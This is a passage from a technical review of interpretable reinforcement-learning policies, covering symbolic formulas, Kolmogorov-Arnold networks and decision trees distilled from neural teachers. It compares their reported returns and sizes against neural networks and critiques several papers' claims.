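The network draws each symbol at random, so the probability $p_\theta(f)$ of a whole formula $f$ is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. The formula then controls the car for some episodes, and its average return $R(f)$ serves as the network's reward. The update follows the gradient

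$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(f)-R_\epsilon)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(f)\ \big|\ R(f)\ge R_\epsilon\big],$$

where $R_\epsilon$ is the return that only the best fraction $\epsilon$ of formulas reaches. With 1,000 formulas and $\epsilon=0.05$, the network learns from the best 50 and ignores the rest. This is a risk-seeking policy gradient. It suits the problem because the search needs only one good formula, however bad the average one is.

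In DSP, only the recurrent network has to be differentiable. The formula plays the role that a single action plays in the ordinary policy gradient, so it could even contain a hard threshold. DSP needs more data than PPO because it has to run whole episodes to get one reward for one formula, while PPO learns from every time step. A separate procedure, such as Bayesian optimisation, then tunes the formula's constants.

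DSP also uses a neural policy when there are several actions, because the number of possible combinations of formulas grows very quickly with each added action. Landajuela and colleagues call this method anchoring. For a lander with two engine commands, a trained network first controls both. DSP searches for a main-engine formula while the network controls the side engines, then fixes that formula and searches for a side-engine formula, so the finished policy contains no network.

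### Pruning a network of operators

*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the formula differentiable. Its method, ESPL, starts with an MLP-like network whose units are mathematical operators. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, multiplications and divisions. Every layer also receives the original state and the outputs of all earlier layers, so a sine in the last layer can act directly on a raw state feature.

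At first this network is an enormous formula. ESPL shortens it by giving each connection $i$ a probability $p_i$ of staying. A random draw sets a mask $m_i$ to 1 with that probability and to 0 otherwise, and the network uses $w_im_i$ as the connection's weight. The training loss includes

$$L_{\text{select}}=\max\Big(\sum_ip_i-l_{\min},\,0\Big).$$

The sum is the expected number of remaining connections, and $l_{\min}$ falls from the full number of connections to a small target during training. Unlike an L1 penalty, this loss does not depend on the size of the weights, so it does not shrink the weights of the connections that remain. The masks use Gumbel noise and a straight-through gradient.

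In ICCT, Gumbel noise left the choice of features unsettled at the end of training. In ESPL, the probabilities end up within 0.0005 of 0 or 1 on average, so the final draw gives practically the same formula every time, with almost no conversion loss. Between 0.3% and 1.6% of the connections remain.

ESPL trains from scratch with SAC, using a neural critic and a small network that sets the spread of the exploratory actions. It discards both after training. The path selection matters most on the harder tasks. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with an L1 penalty, the return on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot with four joints, fell from 309 to 7.

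The next table compares ESPL with DSP and a regression baseline that fits a formula to the recorded actions of a trained neural policy. Returns are averages over 1,000 test episodes.

| Task | Return: regression | Return: DSP | Return: ESPL | Episodes: DSP | Episodes: ESPL | Length: DSP | Length: ESPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 211.8 | 1000 | 1000 | 2 million | 500 | 3 | 3 |
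| MountainCar | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 2 million | 500 | 4 | 6 |
| Pendulum | −1206.9 | −155.4 | −151.7 | 2 million | 500 | 8 | 7 |
| Double pendulum | 637.2 | 9149.9 | 9359.9 | 2 million | 500 | 1 | 15 |
| Pendulum swing-up | −19.2 | 891.9 | 890.4 | 2 million | 500 | 19 | 13 |
| LunarLander | 56.1 | 261.4 | 283.6 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Hopper | 47.4 | 2122.4 | 2442.5 | 400,000 | 3,000 | 12 | 24.6 |
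| BipedalWalker | −110.8 | 311.8 | 309.4 | 400,000 | 2,000 | 12.5 | 17 |

A formula's length is the number of operators and terms per action. A variable and its coefficient count as one term, so ESPL's formula for CartPole, $17.17\theta+1.2\dot\theta$, has a length of 3.

ESPL needed 4,000 times fewer episodes than DSP on the five pendulum, cart and car tasks and about 130 to 400 times fewer on the other three, so Guo and colleagues' claim of thousands of times fewer holds only for the first five. ESPL's formulas average about 13 symbols against DSP's 8, which Guo and colleagues call only slightly longer. On the double pendulum, DSP's single-term formula earned 98% of the return of ESPL's 15-symbol formula.

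All the symbolic scores come from the best of several runs, whereas the ICCT scores are averages over five runs. Choosing the best run also affects comparisons between formulas and networks. Landajuela and colleagues report that DSP had a better average rank than seven neural algorithms over these eight tasks. When Guo and colleagues took the best of three runs for each neural algorithm as well, DSP ranked fifth of ten methods, behind ESPL and three neural algorithms.

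### Reading a landing formula

For the main engine in LunarLander, ESPL learned

$$a_1=(0.14-2.57\,v_y)\big(0.48-0.68\ln(0.5h)\big)-1.44.$$

Here $h$ is the height above the landing pad and $v_y$ is the vertical velocity (negative when descending), both in the simulator's scaled units. A final function squashes the command to between $-1$ and 1, and the engine stays off when the command is negative.

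Suppose the lander is falling at 0.5. At a height of 1, the brackets are 1.43 and 0.95, which gives $a_1=-0.08$, so the engine is off. At a height of 0.2, the second bracket rises to 2.05 and $a_1$ to 1.47, so the engine runs at nearly full power. The formula therefore brakes harder near the ground, as a pilot would.

The logarithm has no value at a height of zero. ESPL's software raises any logarithm input below 0.001 to 0.001, and it sets a quotient to zero when the denominator is below 0.01. During training, a penalty discourages inputs in these ranges, and Guo and colleagues found that this penalty stayed very small. Anyone who copies a printed formula into a controller still has to copy these rules.

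The CartPole formula is simple enough that Guo and colleagues could analyse its stability. They linearised the equations of motion around the upright position and computed the eigenvalues, whose real parts indicate how fast a small disturbance grows or fades. Two had a real part of $-26.3$, and two were zero. They concluded that the system is stable, citing the Hartman-Grobman theorem, but that theorem applies only when no real part is zero. The negative pair does mean that the pole returns to upright after a small push. The two zeros correspond to the motion of the cart. The formula doesn't include the cart's position or speed, so nothing in the policy stops it from slowly rolling away.

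Guo and colleagues also trained networks to produce a new formula for each new version of a task, after a few trial episodes. The formulas for carts with different motor strengths and pole lengths kept the form $c_1\theta+c_2\dot\theta+b$. Both coefficients tended to be larger when the pole was longer or the motor weaker, as expected. An engineer can read each of these formulas but cannot predict which one the networks would produce for another cart.

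### Fitting a formula beside a neural policy

*S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps a neural network as the main learner and trains it with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. From episode 400, genetic programming fits a formula to the network's action probabilities every ten episodes. It starts from 2,000 candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit best, and combines and alters them over many generations. This search finds both the formula's structure and its constants, so only the network is trained by gradients.

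During training, the formula also chooses the actions in every tenth episode between episodes 500 and 1,800, and the network learns from the results. Each of these samples is weighted by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{sym}}(a\mid s)$, the network's probability for the action divided by the formula's. For example, if the action is pushing the cart right, and its probability is 0.75 under the network and 0.6 under the formula, the sample's weight is 1.25.

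After 2,000 episodes, S-REINFORCE averaged 198 on a version of CartPole with a maximum of 200, compared with 189 for plain REINFORCE. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line, S-REINFORCE scored $-110$ and REINFORCE $-162$. Both failed on LunarLander, scoring $-275$ and $-295$ respectively. These scores seem to come from the agent that mostly acts through its network, so they don't measure how well the formulas would do alone.

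For CartPole, the fitted probability of pushing right is $0.48+2\theta+0.595\dot\theta$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ is its angular velocity. When the pole leans right by 0.1 radians and is not moving, this gives 0.68. At 0.15 radians and 0.5 radians per second, it gives 1.08, so the probability of pushing left is $-0.08$. Dutta and colleagues replace negative probabilities with 0.5, which gives the wrong push a substantial chance when the pole is falling fastest.

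The LunarLander formula shows a possible reason for the failure. The mean command for the side engines is

$$\mu=0.95\,\frac{\varphi\,\dot\varphi\,c}{h},$$

where $\varphi$ is the tilt, $\dot\varphi$ the angular velocity, $h$ the height, and $c$ equals 1 when one particular leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. During flight the mean command is therefore zero. After contact, the formula divides by a height close to zero. The trained network may behave differently, since the formula only approximates it, but nobody should deploy this formula.

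When a policy acts on camera images, a neural network can also supply the inputs to its formulas. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffSES, which learns to play video games in three stages. PPO trains a neural policy on the images, genetic programming fits formulas to that policy's outputs, and the last stage refines the formulas, using gradients to adjust their coefficients. The formulas take features of objects in the scene instead of pixels, so a separate neural detector has to find those objects throughout play. A reader can follow the formulas' arithmetic but has to trust the features the detector supplies.

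Neural guidance can also make up for poor exploration. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) uses an operator network like ESPL's to turn predicted object coordinates into actions. According to the paper, such an actor may not be able to represent every policy and may therefore explore badly, so the method adds neural guidance.

### Curves on the connections

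Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) also learn the functions themselves. Each connection in a KAN has a learnable one-dimensional curve instead of the single number used in an MLP, and each unit only adds up its inputs instead of applying a fixed function. The curve is the sum of a fixed basis function and a spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. Training adjusts the spline's coefficients with ordinary gradients, so a KAN can serve directly as the actor in PPO.

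The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded region can be written as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\psi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big),$$

with one-dimensional functions $\psi_{q,p}$ and $\Phi_q$. The formula has two layers. With only one layer, a KAN's output is a plain sum, $\mu=\sum_p\psi_p(x_p)$, and a person can plot each curve, read off its height at the current input and add the heights. But the theorem no longer applies. A sum of this kind cannot express the landing formula above, in which the height changes how strongly the engine responds to speed. A second layer allows such interactions, but its curves take sums of other curves as input, and those sums usually have no physical meaning.

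Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, used the one-layer form for a controller that divides network traffic between a private link and the public internet. The action $a$ runs from $-1$ to 1, and higher values put more traffic on the private link. The actor has ten inputs and therefore ten curves, and the critic is an MLP. After PPO training, Singh and colleagues fitted the curves with simple functions such as squares and logarithms and dropped the inputs that contributed little. For a reward that penalises lost data, this gave

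$$a\approx1.9-1.1\Big(\tfrac23\Delta\lambda+1\Big)^2-\tfrac25\lambda_i+\tfrac{10}{3}d_i+\tfrac1{10}u_i.$$

Here $\Delta\lambda$ is the latest change in total demand, and $\lambda_i$, $d_i$ and $u_i$ are the demand, delay and utilisation of the internet link. When all four are zero, $a$ is 0.8, so most traffic takes the private link. If demand rises by 0.3, $a$ drops to about 0.32 and the internet link takes a larger share. A longer delay on the internet link moves traffic back to the private link. Over 100 episodes, the formula scored $-13.56$, compared with $-13.28$ for the KAN and $-13.13$ for an MLP. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which are above 3.

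For a different reward, based on throughput, the extracted formula includes the term $-\frac{30}{32}l_i$, where $l_i$ is the share of data lost on the internet link. More loss on that link therefore sends more traffic to it. Singh and colleagues admit that this is counter-intuitive but call the contribution negligible next to that of load, since losses only reach about 0.15. The effect is not negligible, however, because a loss of 0.15 lowers $a$ by 0.14, while the term for total demand, $-\lambda/5$, changes $a$ by only about 0.2 over the whole simulated range of demand. The formula makes this behaviour easy to find but doesn't show why training produced it.

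Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use KANs for both the policy and the value function in a simulated lettuce greenhouse, mainly because they expect KANs to represent its nonlinear climate better than MLPs. They cite earlier studies for the interpretability of KANs. The features of their own design that they call interpretable include a budget for climate violations and the multiplier that enforces it. Both are part of the training objective, not the policy.

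The controller raised profit by 2.91% and cut climate violations by 18.65% compared with ordinary PPO, but these results don't show whether the policy is readable. The policy takes 62 numbers as input, most of them weather forecasts, and sets heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide. Even a one-layer KAN would need 186 curves, one for each pair of input and output. A person could plot them all, but would still have to add up the values of 62 curves to predict one heating command.

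### When a formula is harder to read than a tree

Short formulas work well where one smooth response covers the whole task, as in pole balancing. Guo and colleagues had ten researchers rate ESPL's formulas. The CartPole formula scored 5 out of 5, but the one for Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored only 2.6. The formula for one of Hopper's three commands includes a fraction with the exponential of a product of two weighted sums in both its numerator and denominator. A reader can't isolate the effect of one joint because it depends on the values of several others. In a tree, the reader can at least follow one test at a time.

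Unnecessary functions can also hide a simple rule. ESPL's policy for MountainCar is $8.06\sin(9.73v-0.18)+1.26$, where $v$ is the car's velocity. Since $v$ stays between $-0.07$ and $0.07$, the sine is close to a straight line, and the command changes sign at almost exactly zero velocity. The policy therefore accelerates the car in its direction of travel, a rule that is easier to read in SYMPOL's tree.

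Dutta and colleagues also used S-REINFORCE to design molecules, and the resulting formulas contain cosines of inputs that can only be 0 or 1. For such an input $s$, $\cos s$ is about $1-0.46s$, so the cosine only makes a linear term look periodic. A decision tree would test whether the input is 1.

Formulas also mix units. A test in a tree compares a height with a height, and an engineer can judge whether the threshold makes sense. ESPL's landing formula multiplies a velocity by the logarithm of a height, which is not a quantity that engineers use. Its constants 0.68 and 2.57 have no meaning on their own. (Linear leaves mix units as well, but each coefficient can at least be read as the change in action per unit of one feature.)

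A tree's thresholds also show where its behaviour changes, but with a formula the reader has to calculate this. In the landing formula, the engine starts when the lander falls faster than 0.53 at a height of 1, and faster than 0.22 at a height of 0.2. Neither number appears in the formula, so the reader has to set the command to zero and solve for the velocity at each height.

The formula for the side engines hides a more important change. It includes the term

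$$\cos\big(0.78\sin(4.15x-0.05)+1.98\big),$$

where $x$ is the horizontal distance from the pad. As the lander drifts to the right, the correction from this term grows until $x$ is about 0.39. It then shrinks, because the sine has passed its peak, and at about 0.78 it is the same as directly above the pad.

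## Copying a neural network into a readable policy

Thresholds and operators have no useful derivative, so direct gradient training needs many workarounds. Distillation avoids this problem by training a neural network, the teacher, with ordinary reinforcement learning and then fitting a readable policy, the student, to the network's actions. Fitting the student is supervised learning, so a standard routine such as CART, which adds one split at a time, can build a tree without gradients. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) starts from an earlier finding that networks often outperform simpler models because they are easier to train rather than because they can represent more. If that holds for control, a good small policy may exist even where direct training can't find it.

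### How small errors grow

In the simplest version, called behaviour cloning, the teacher drives the car while a computer records every state and action. The student is the tree that best predicts the recorded actions. But a good teacher keeps a safe distance, so the recordings contain almost no short gaps. If the tree brakes slightly late and the gap shrinks to 10 metres, it has no examples of what to do. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can shrink the gap further.

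Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let $J$ be the total cost of a drive of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step. If the student $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the teacher $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

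The bound has two factors of $T$ because a longer drive gives the student more chances to make a first mistake and more steps for that mistake to spoil. Suppose a drive lasts 1,000 steps and $\epsilon=0.001$. On recorded data, the student makes about one mistake per drive. If every action after its first mistake is also wrong, it averages 368 mistakes per drive when it drives the car itself. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of $T$.

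### DAgger

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data from the states that the student reaches:

1. Record the teacher driving and fit a first tree to its actions.
2. Let the newest tree drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and fit a new tree to the whole set.
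5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

When the gap shrinks to 10 metres under the first tree's control, the teacher labels that state "brake hard", and the next tree can include a rule for it. This labelling is easy with a neural teacher, because a computer can evaluate the network in any state. A human teacher would have to label thousands of situations without controlling the car.

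With DAgger, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single student of the chosen form could reach on the states from all $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher recovers quickly from the student's mistakes, $u$ stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$.

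This guarantee has two weaknesses for readable policies. In pole balancing, one wrong push can drop the pole and lose all later reward, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, but the loss for decision trees isn't convex, as Bastani and colleagues note. DAgger with trees is therefore a heuristic, and so is their own method, VIPER.

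### VIPER's weights

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher equally. Bastani and colleagues use a chain of states to show that this can be misleading. The teacher moves left and turns off at one state to collect a large reward. A student that always moves left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at that state, but earns nothing. A student that always moves right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but earns nearly the full reward from a state at the other end.

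VIPER therefore gives each state $s$ the weight

$$w(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $V^*$ is the teacher's expected return from that state and $Q^*$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ first. The weight is the loss from the worst possible action. With a gap of 60 metres, the car's return might be 50 after the best action and 49 after the worst, so the weight is 1. At 10 metres, the returns might be 40 and $-60$, so the weight is 100. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data in proportion to these weights, so a short-gap state appears 100 times as often and the tree spends its limited number of splits where they matter.

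On the video game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle as input, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. A tree of 769 nodes is too large to read from top to bottom, and Marton and colleagues remark that trees of this size are more for systematic verification than for reading. VIPER's main purpose was to make proofs about policies practical.

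The weights are harder to define for a robot's motor commands. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, could not use them with SAC teachers, whose actions are continuous, or with PPO teachers, which have no $Q$ function. When a teacher lacks a $Q$ function, Bastani and colleagues use $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$ instead. This makes sense for discrete actions, since a confident teacher gives bad actions a very low probability. But for a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, the weight depends only on how far the mean action is from the motor's farther limit. States where the teacher uses extreme torque would get the largest weights, whether or not a mistake there matters.

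### Distilled trees on the ICCT tasks

Paleja and colleagues used plain imitation and DAgger as baselines for ICCT. The teacher was their largest neural network, with 67,000 to 83,000 parameters. All the trees in the table have constant leaves.

| Task | Neural teacher | Plain copy | DAgger copy | ICCT, constant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1000 | 155.0 | 776.6 | 984.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 298.5 | −285.5 | 184.7 | 192.4 |
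| Lane Keeping | 478.2 | −359.0 | 395.2 | 374.2 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 121.7 | 123.2 | 121.5 | 120.5 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1011.9 | 503.2 | 1249.4 | 1271.7 |
| Figure-8 | 1104.3 | 831.1 | 1113.8 | 1003.8 |

Plain imitation failed on five of the six tasks, even though its trees had 256 leaves on those five. The DAgger trees had only 16 to 32, so the plain imitation trees had enough leaves but lacked the right training data. The exception was the Single-Lane Ring, a forgiving task on which every method except the hardened soft trees scored between 120 and 124.

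On Figure-8, the DAgger tree scored highest of the methods Paleja and colleagues tested, including its teacher. It led the teacher by 9.5 points, but each score has a standard error of about 9, so the two are practically equal. On the Multi-Lane Ring, the teacher network's score varied widely between training runs, with a standard error of 141, while the tree's standard error was only 3.4. This suggests that the tree copied one of the better networks, which may explain its large apparent lead over the teacher on that task.

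ICCT with constant leaves and the DAgger trees each scored higher on three tasks, and ICCT's lead was large only on Inverted Pendulum. Paleja and colleagues conclude that this version of ICCT widely outperforms the distilled trees on three tasks and is competitive on the others, which overstates its advantage over DAgger. With two features per leaf, ICCT beat the DAgger trees on every task except Figure-8, but those two kinds of tree differ in their leaves as well as their training. Distillation can also produce linear leaves. Bastani and colleagues copied a classical controller for balancing a pole on a cart into a tree with one test and two linear rules, and the tree earned the maximum reward of 200.

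Kohler and colleagues provide broader evidence from about 40,000 distilled policies. Their students were linear rules, ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small neural networks. DAgger clearly outperformed plain imitation on classic control tasks and on simulated robots in MuJoCo. Students almost always matched their teachers on the classic tasks but on average fell short on the robots, even with the best imitation method. These averages cover all types of student, so they don't show how much of the shortfall is due to trees.

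### Working from fixed recordings

DAgger needs a simulator or a robot on which a half-trained student can safely make mistakes. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, propose a method called EXPLAIN that learns from a fixed set of recordings, which must include the teacher's value estimates for every action. It derives its training objective from a lower bound on the student's return. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

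$$J_I-J_E\ \ge\ \bar A-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert\pi_I-\pi_E\rVert_\infty^2.$$

$J$ is a return, so higher is better. The subscript $I$ marks the interpretable student and $E$ the expert teacher. The term $\bar A$ adds up the teacher's estimated advantages for the actions the student would choose in the teacher's states. The last term accounts for the student drifting into other states. It depends on the largest difference between the two policies in any state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities.

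The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction in front of the squared difference is 495,000. If the student makes one action one percentage point more likely than the teacher does, and another one point less likely, the difference is 0.02 and the last term is 198, which exceeds the highest possible return of 100. EXPLAIN replaces the fraction with a user-set weight, 0.01 or 0.001 in the published experiments, so in practice the bound motivates the objective but doesn't guarantee the student's performance.

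Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN with linear students and six random seeds. On a pendulum task with 100 discrete actions, the advantage term gave a higher average return and less variation than imitation alone. The term suits this task because several of the 100 actions produce almost the same push, and it doesn't penalise the student for swapping one for another, as plain imitation does. On a mountain car task with 50 actions, imitation alone was enough.

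The student policies are linear but not especially short. For the pendulum, the student scores each of 100 actions using four state variables, which requires 400 weights plus offsets. Dispoto and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work. With continuous actions, a single linear formula could replace the 100 scores.

A cheaper way to cover mistakes is to disturb the teacher while recording it. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, added random noise to the actions of a neural pendulum controller, so the recordings also contain its recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra input,

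$$P=\theta+K_d\dot\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity, and $K_d$ a constant chosen by the designer. A single test on $P$ draws a slanted line through the plane of angle and velocity, which would otherwise take many tests on the separate variables. In the car example, $g-2v$ would be an input of the same kind.

The resulting tree, with a maximum depth of 7, balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. But Al-Tamari and Kadour didn't test the noise and the extra input separately, so either might account for the success. The input also contains much of the solution, because a force proportional to $P$ is a textbook pole-balancing controller. The symbolic policy of Guo and colleagues for CartPole has the same form. The tree approximates this one-line rule with a step function, whose jumps make the motor switch direction rapidly, which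 could wear out a real machine.

The pole stayed within limits in fifty simulated episodes, which does not prove that the motion is stable, although Al-Tamari and Kadour consider it proof. The reported swing of about $-0.5$ to $+0.5$ radians is probably wrong, because an episode ends as soon as the angle exceeds 0.209 radians, and every episode ran to its full length.

### Pruning a copied tree

A tree-fitting routine may use every leaf it is allowed, even on an easy task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled published networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned the trees. Two of their pruning methods use only the tree's depth or the mix of actions in its nodes. The third, DACP, runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones, and measures the return again.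 If the return has fallen too far, DACP splits the batch in half and tries each half separately to isolate the nodes that can't be removed without lowering the return too much.

The user limits how much return the tree may lose in each step and overall. Suppose the original tree scores 200, with a limit of 20 points per step and a floor of 120. A tree that scores 170 may drop to 150 in the next step, but one that scores 130 may drop only to 120. Checking the return matters because a rarely used rule can be vital. An emergency braking rule might act once in a thousand drives, but DACP would keep it only if an emergency occurs during the test episodes.

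DACP did better than the other two methods on most of the ten tasks. On Lunar Lander with continuous engine commands, the scores did not fall steadily:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves scored above the landing threshold of 200, while trees with almost four times as many leaves scored far below it. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that had overfitted. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since returns varied so much between episodes and picking the best tree from a long series favours lucky scores. Testing the chosen tree on a separate set of episodes would help to settle this.

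Still, 32 leaves seem to be about enough for this task, no matter how the tree is trained. The pruned tree scored 206, the DAgger tree of Paleja and colleagues scored 185, and their ICCT with 32 constant leaves scored 192. The comparison is rough because the teachers and test conditions differed.

Policies for walking and running robots were much harder to copy, even before pruning. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 5,023 compared with its teacher's 8,898, and the tree for the two-legged Walker2d scored 1,815 compared with 3,917. Bastani and colleagues had preserved 96% of a weaker teacher's return on HalfCheetah, but their tree had 9,757 nodes. For these robots, it seems that a tree with constant leaves can't both perform well and be readable.

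### Copying compared with direct training

Distillation depends on a good teacher. When the network failed in Vos and Verwer's maze, VIPER's copy failed too. Even a good teacher can be a poor model for a small student. A network might make the car brake a little harder with every metre of gap it loses, which a tree with two constant leaves can't do. The best two-leaf tree might brake early and firmly, but imitation trains the tree to stay close to the network's actions, not to drive as well as a two-leaf tree can. VIPER's weights reduce this mismatch but don't remove it.

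In distillation, the network explores and learns the task, so the tree only has to fit labelled data. An engineer can fit trees of many sizes to one network without repeating the reinforcement learning, and can reuse a network someone else trained. For trees with constant leaves, the results of Paleja and colleagues give no general reason to prefer training them directly with reinforcement learning.

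Paleja and colleagues also object that a distilled tree only approximates the network. As Rudin warned, this is a serious fault if the network stays in control and the tree is used to explain it. At ten decisions per second, a tree that matches 99% of the network's decisions would still differ from it about once every ten seconds.

The objection no longer applies if the tree itself drives. Its tests and leaves then produce every action, so it describes its own behaviour as faithfully as an ICCT does. The tree may drive worse than the network did, and the effect sizes that Marton and colleagues report for distilled trees measure that loss. An engineer therefore has to test the tree itself rather than rely on the network's test results.

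A tree that will act as the controller needs training examples from the states it reaches itself, which DAgger provides. If the tree is meant to explain the network, it should match the network in the states the network visits, so recordings of the network's own runs are the more natural training data. The tree trained on such recordings crashed on Lunar Lander, but it might describe the network's ordinary landings better than the DAgger tree does. Paleja and colleagues did not report how often either tree agreed with the network.

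## Performance against neural networks

Paleja and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the performance of trees and neural networks. They trained ICCTs and MLPs with SAC on the same six tasks, using five random seeds. Three of the tasks were Inverted Pendulum, Lunar Lander and Lane Keeping. The other three were traffic simulations, in which the policy drives one car among simulated human drivers and has to keep all the traffic flowing steadily. The cars drive around a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure of eight.

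The MLPs came in three sizes. The small one has about as many parameters as a sparse ICCT uses when it acts. The medium one has about as many as that ICCT stores during training, including weights for features it doesn't use in the end. The large one has 67,000 to 83,000 parameters, a typical size for continuous control. The table gives average scores with standard errors, then parameter counts in brackets. Its sparse ICCT entry is the best-scoring of the trees with one, two or three features per leaf.

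| Task | Sparse ICCT | ICCT, all features | Small MLP | Medium MLP | Large MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1000 ± 0 (17) | 1000 ± 0 (13) | 1000 ± 0 (79) | 1000 ± 0 (121) | 1000 ± 0 (67,329) |
| Lunar Lander | 275.8 ± 1.5 (133) | 300.5 ± 1.2 (165) | 231.6 ± 49.8 (110) | 288.7 ± 2.8 (222) | 298.5 ± 0.7 (68,610) |
| Lane Keeping | 458.5 ± 6.3 (125) | 476.6 ± 3.1 (253) | 474.7 ± 5.8 (127) | 467.9 ± 8.5 (407) | 478.2 ± 6.7 (69,377) |
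| Single-Lane Ring | 121.9 ± 0.5 (125) | 120.7 ± 0.5 (765) | 121.8 ± 0.6 (151) | 121.8 ± 0.3 (709) | 121.7 ± 0.4 (77,569) |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1280.8 ± 7.7 (269) | 1248.6 ± 3.6 (2,189) | 646.4 ± 151.2 (221) | 1239.5 ± 4.2 (3,266) | 1011.9 ± 141.3 (83,458) |
| Figure-8 | 1088.6 ± 21.6 (125) | 994.1 ± 29.1 (509) | 868.4 ± 100.9 (103) | 1077.7 ± 31.1 (1,021) | 1104.3 ± 9.4 (73,473) |

Inverted Pendulum and the Single-Lane Ring are too easy to separate the methods. On three of the other four tasks, the sparse tree scored below the large MLP, by about 8% on Lunar Lander, 4% on Lane Keeping and 1% on Figure-8. Only the Lunar Lander gap is clearly real, at almost 14 times its standard error. The Lane Keeping gap is about twice its standard error, which is just short of significance at the usual 5% level with five runs per method. The Figure-8 gap is smaller than its standard error.

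Letting every leaf use all the features eliminates the performance gap with neural networks on Lunar Lander and Lane Keeping, but each formula then has 8 or 12 coefficients. On Lunar Lander, a sparse tree may lose little in practice, because its average of 275.8 is still well above the landing threshold of 200.

### The 33% headline

Paleja and colleagues reported in 2022 that ICCTs match or outperform the baselines by up to 33% in driving tasks, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. Paleja, Niu and colleagues repeat the claim in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*.

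The 33% lead comes from the Multi-Lane Ring, where the tree scored 1280.8 and the three MLPs scored 646.4, 1239.5 and 1011.9, an average of 965.9. But an engineer would deploy only one network, so the best MLP is a more useful comparison. The tree beat that network, the medium MLP, by about 3%. This lead is more than four times its standard error, so the tree probably does have a small advantage on this task.

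The parameter ratio seems to come from a different comparison, with the large MLP alone. The large MLP has 83,458 parameters, 310 times as many as the three-feature tree (269) and 592 times as many as the one-feature tree (141). The medium MLP has only 12 times as many as the three-feature tree. If both figures were based on the same network, the three-feature tree would be 3% better than the medium MLP with 12 times fewer parameters, or 27% better than the large MLP with 310 times fewer.

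The large MLP's average is low because some of its training runs went badly. Its standard error over five runs was 141, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 316. The ICCTs had standard errors between 4 and 11 on this task, so they trained much more reliably, which matters to anyone who can do only one training run. But the medium MLP was just as reliable, with a standard error of 4.2, so the failures don't come from neural networks in general. Other settings, such as a lower learning rate, might have prevented them.

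### What the parameter counts show

Paleja and colleagues also conclude that half the tasks require networks with over 65,000 parameters for an effective policy, but their own scores don't support this. The large MLP was the best network on Lunar Lander, Lane Keeping and Figure-8, but the medium MLP reached 97% or 98% of the large one's score on all three, with 222 to 1,021 parameters. On Lane Keeping, the small MLP reached 99% of the large one's score with 127 parameters. It also scored 16 points more than the sparse tree, which has 125 parameters.

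The large reduction in parameters mostly shows that the large MLP was far bigger than these tasks needed. It doesn't show that a tree needs fewer parameters than a network to express a good policy.

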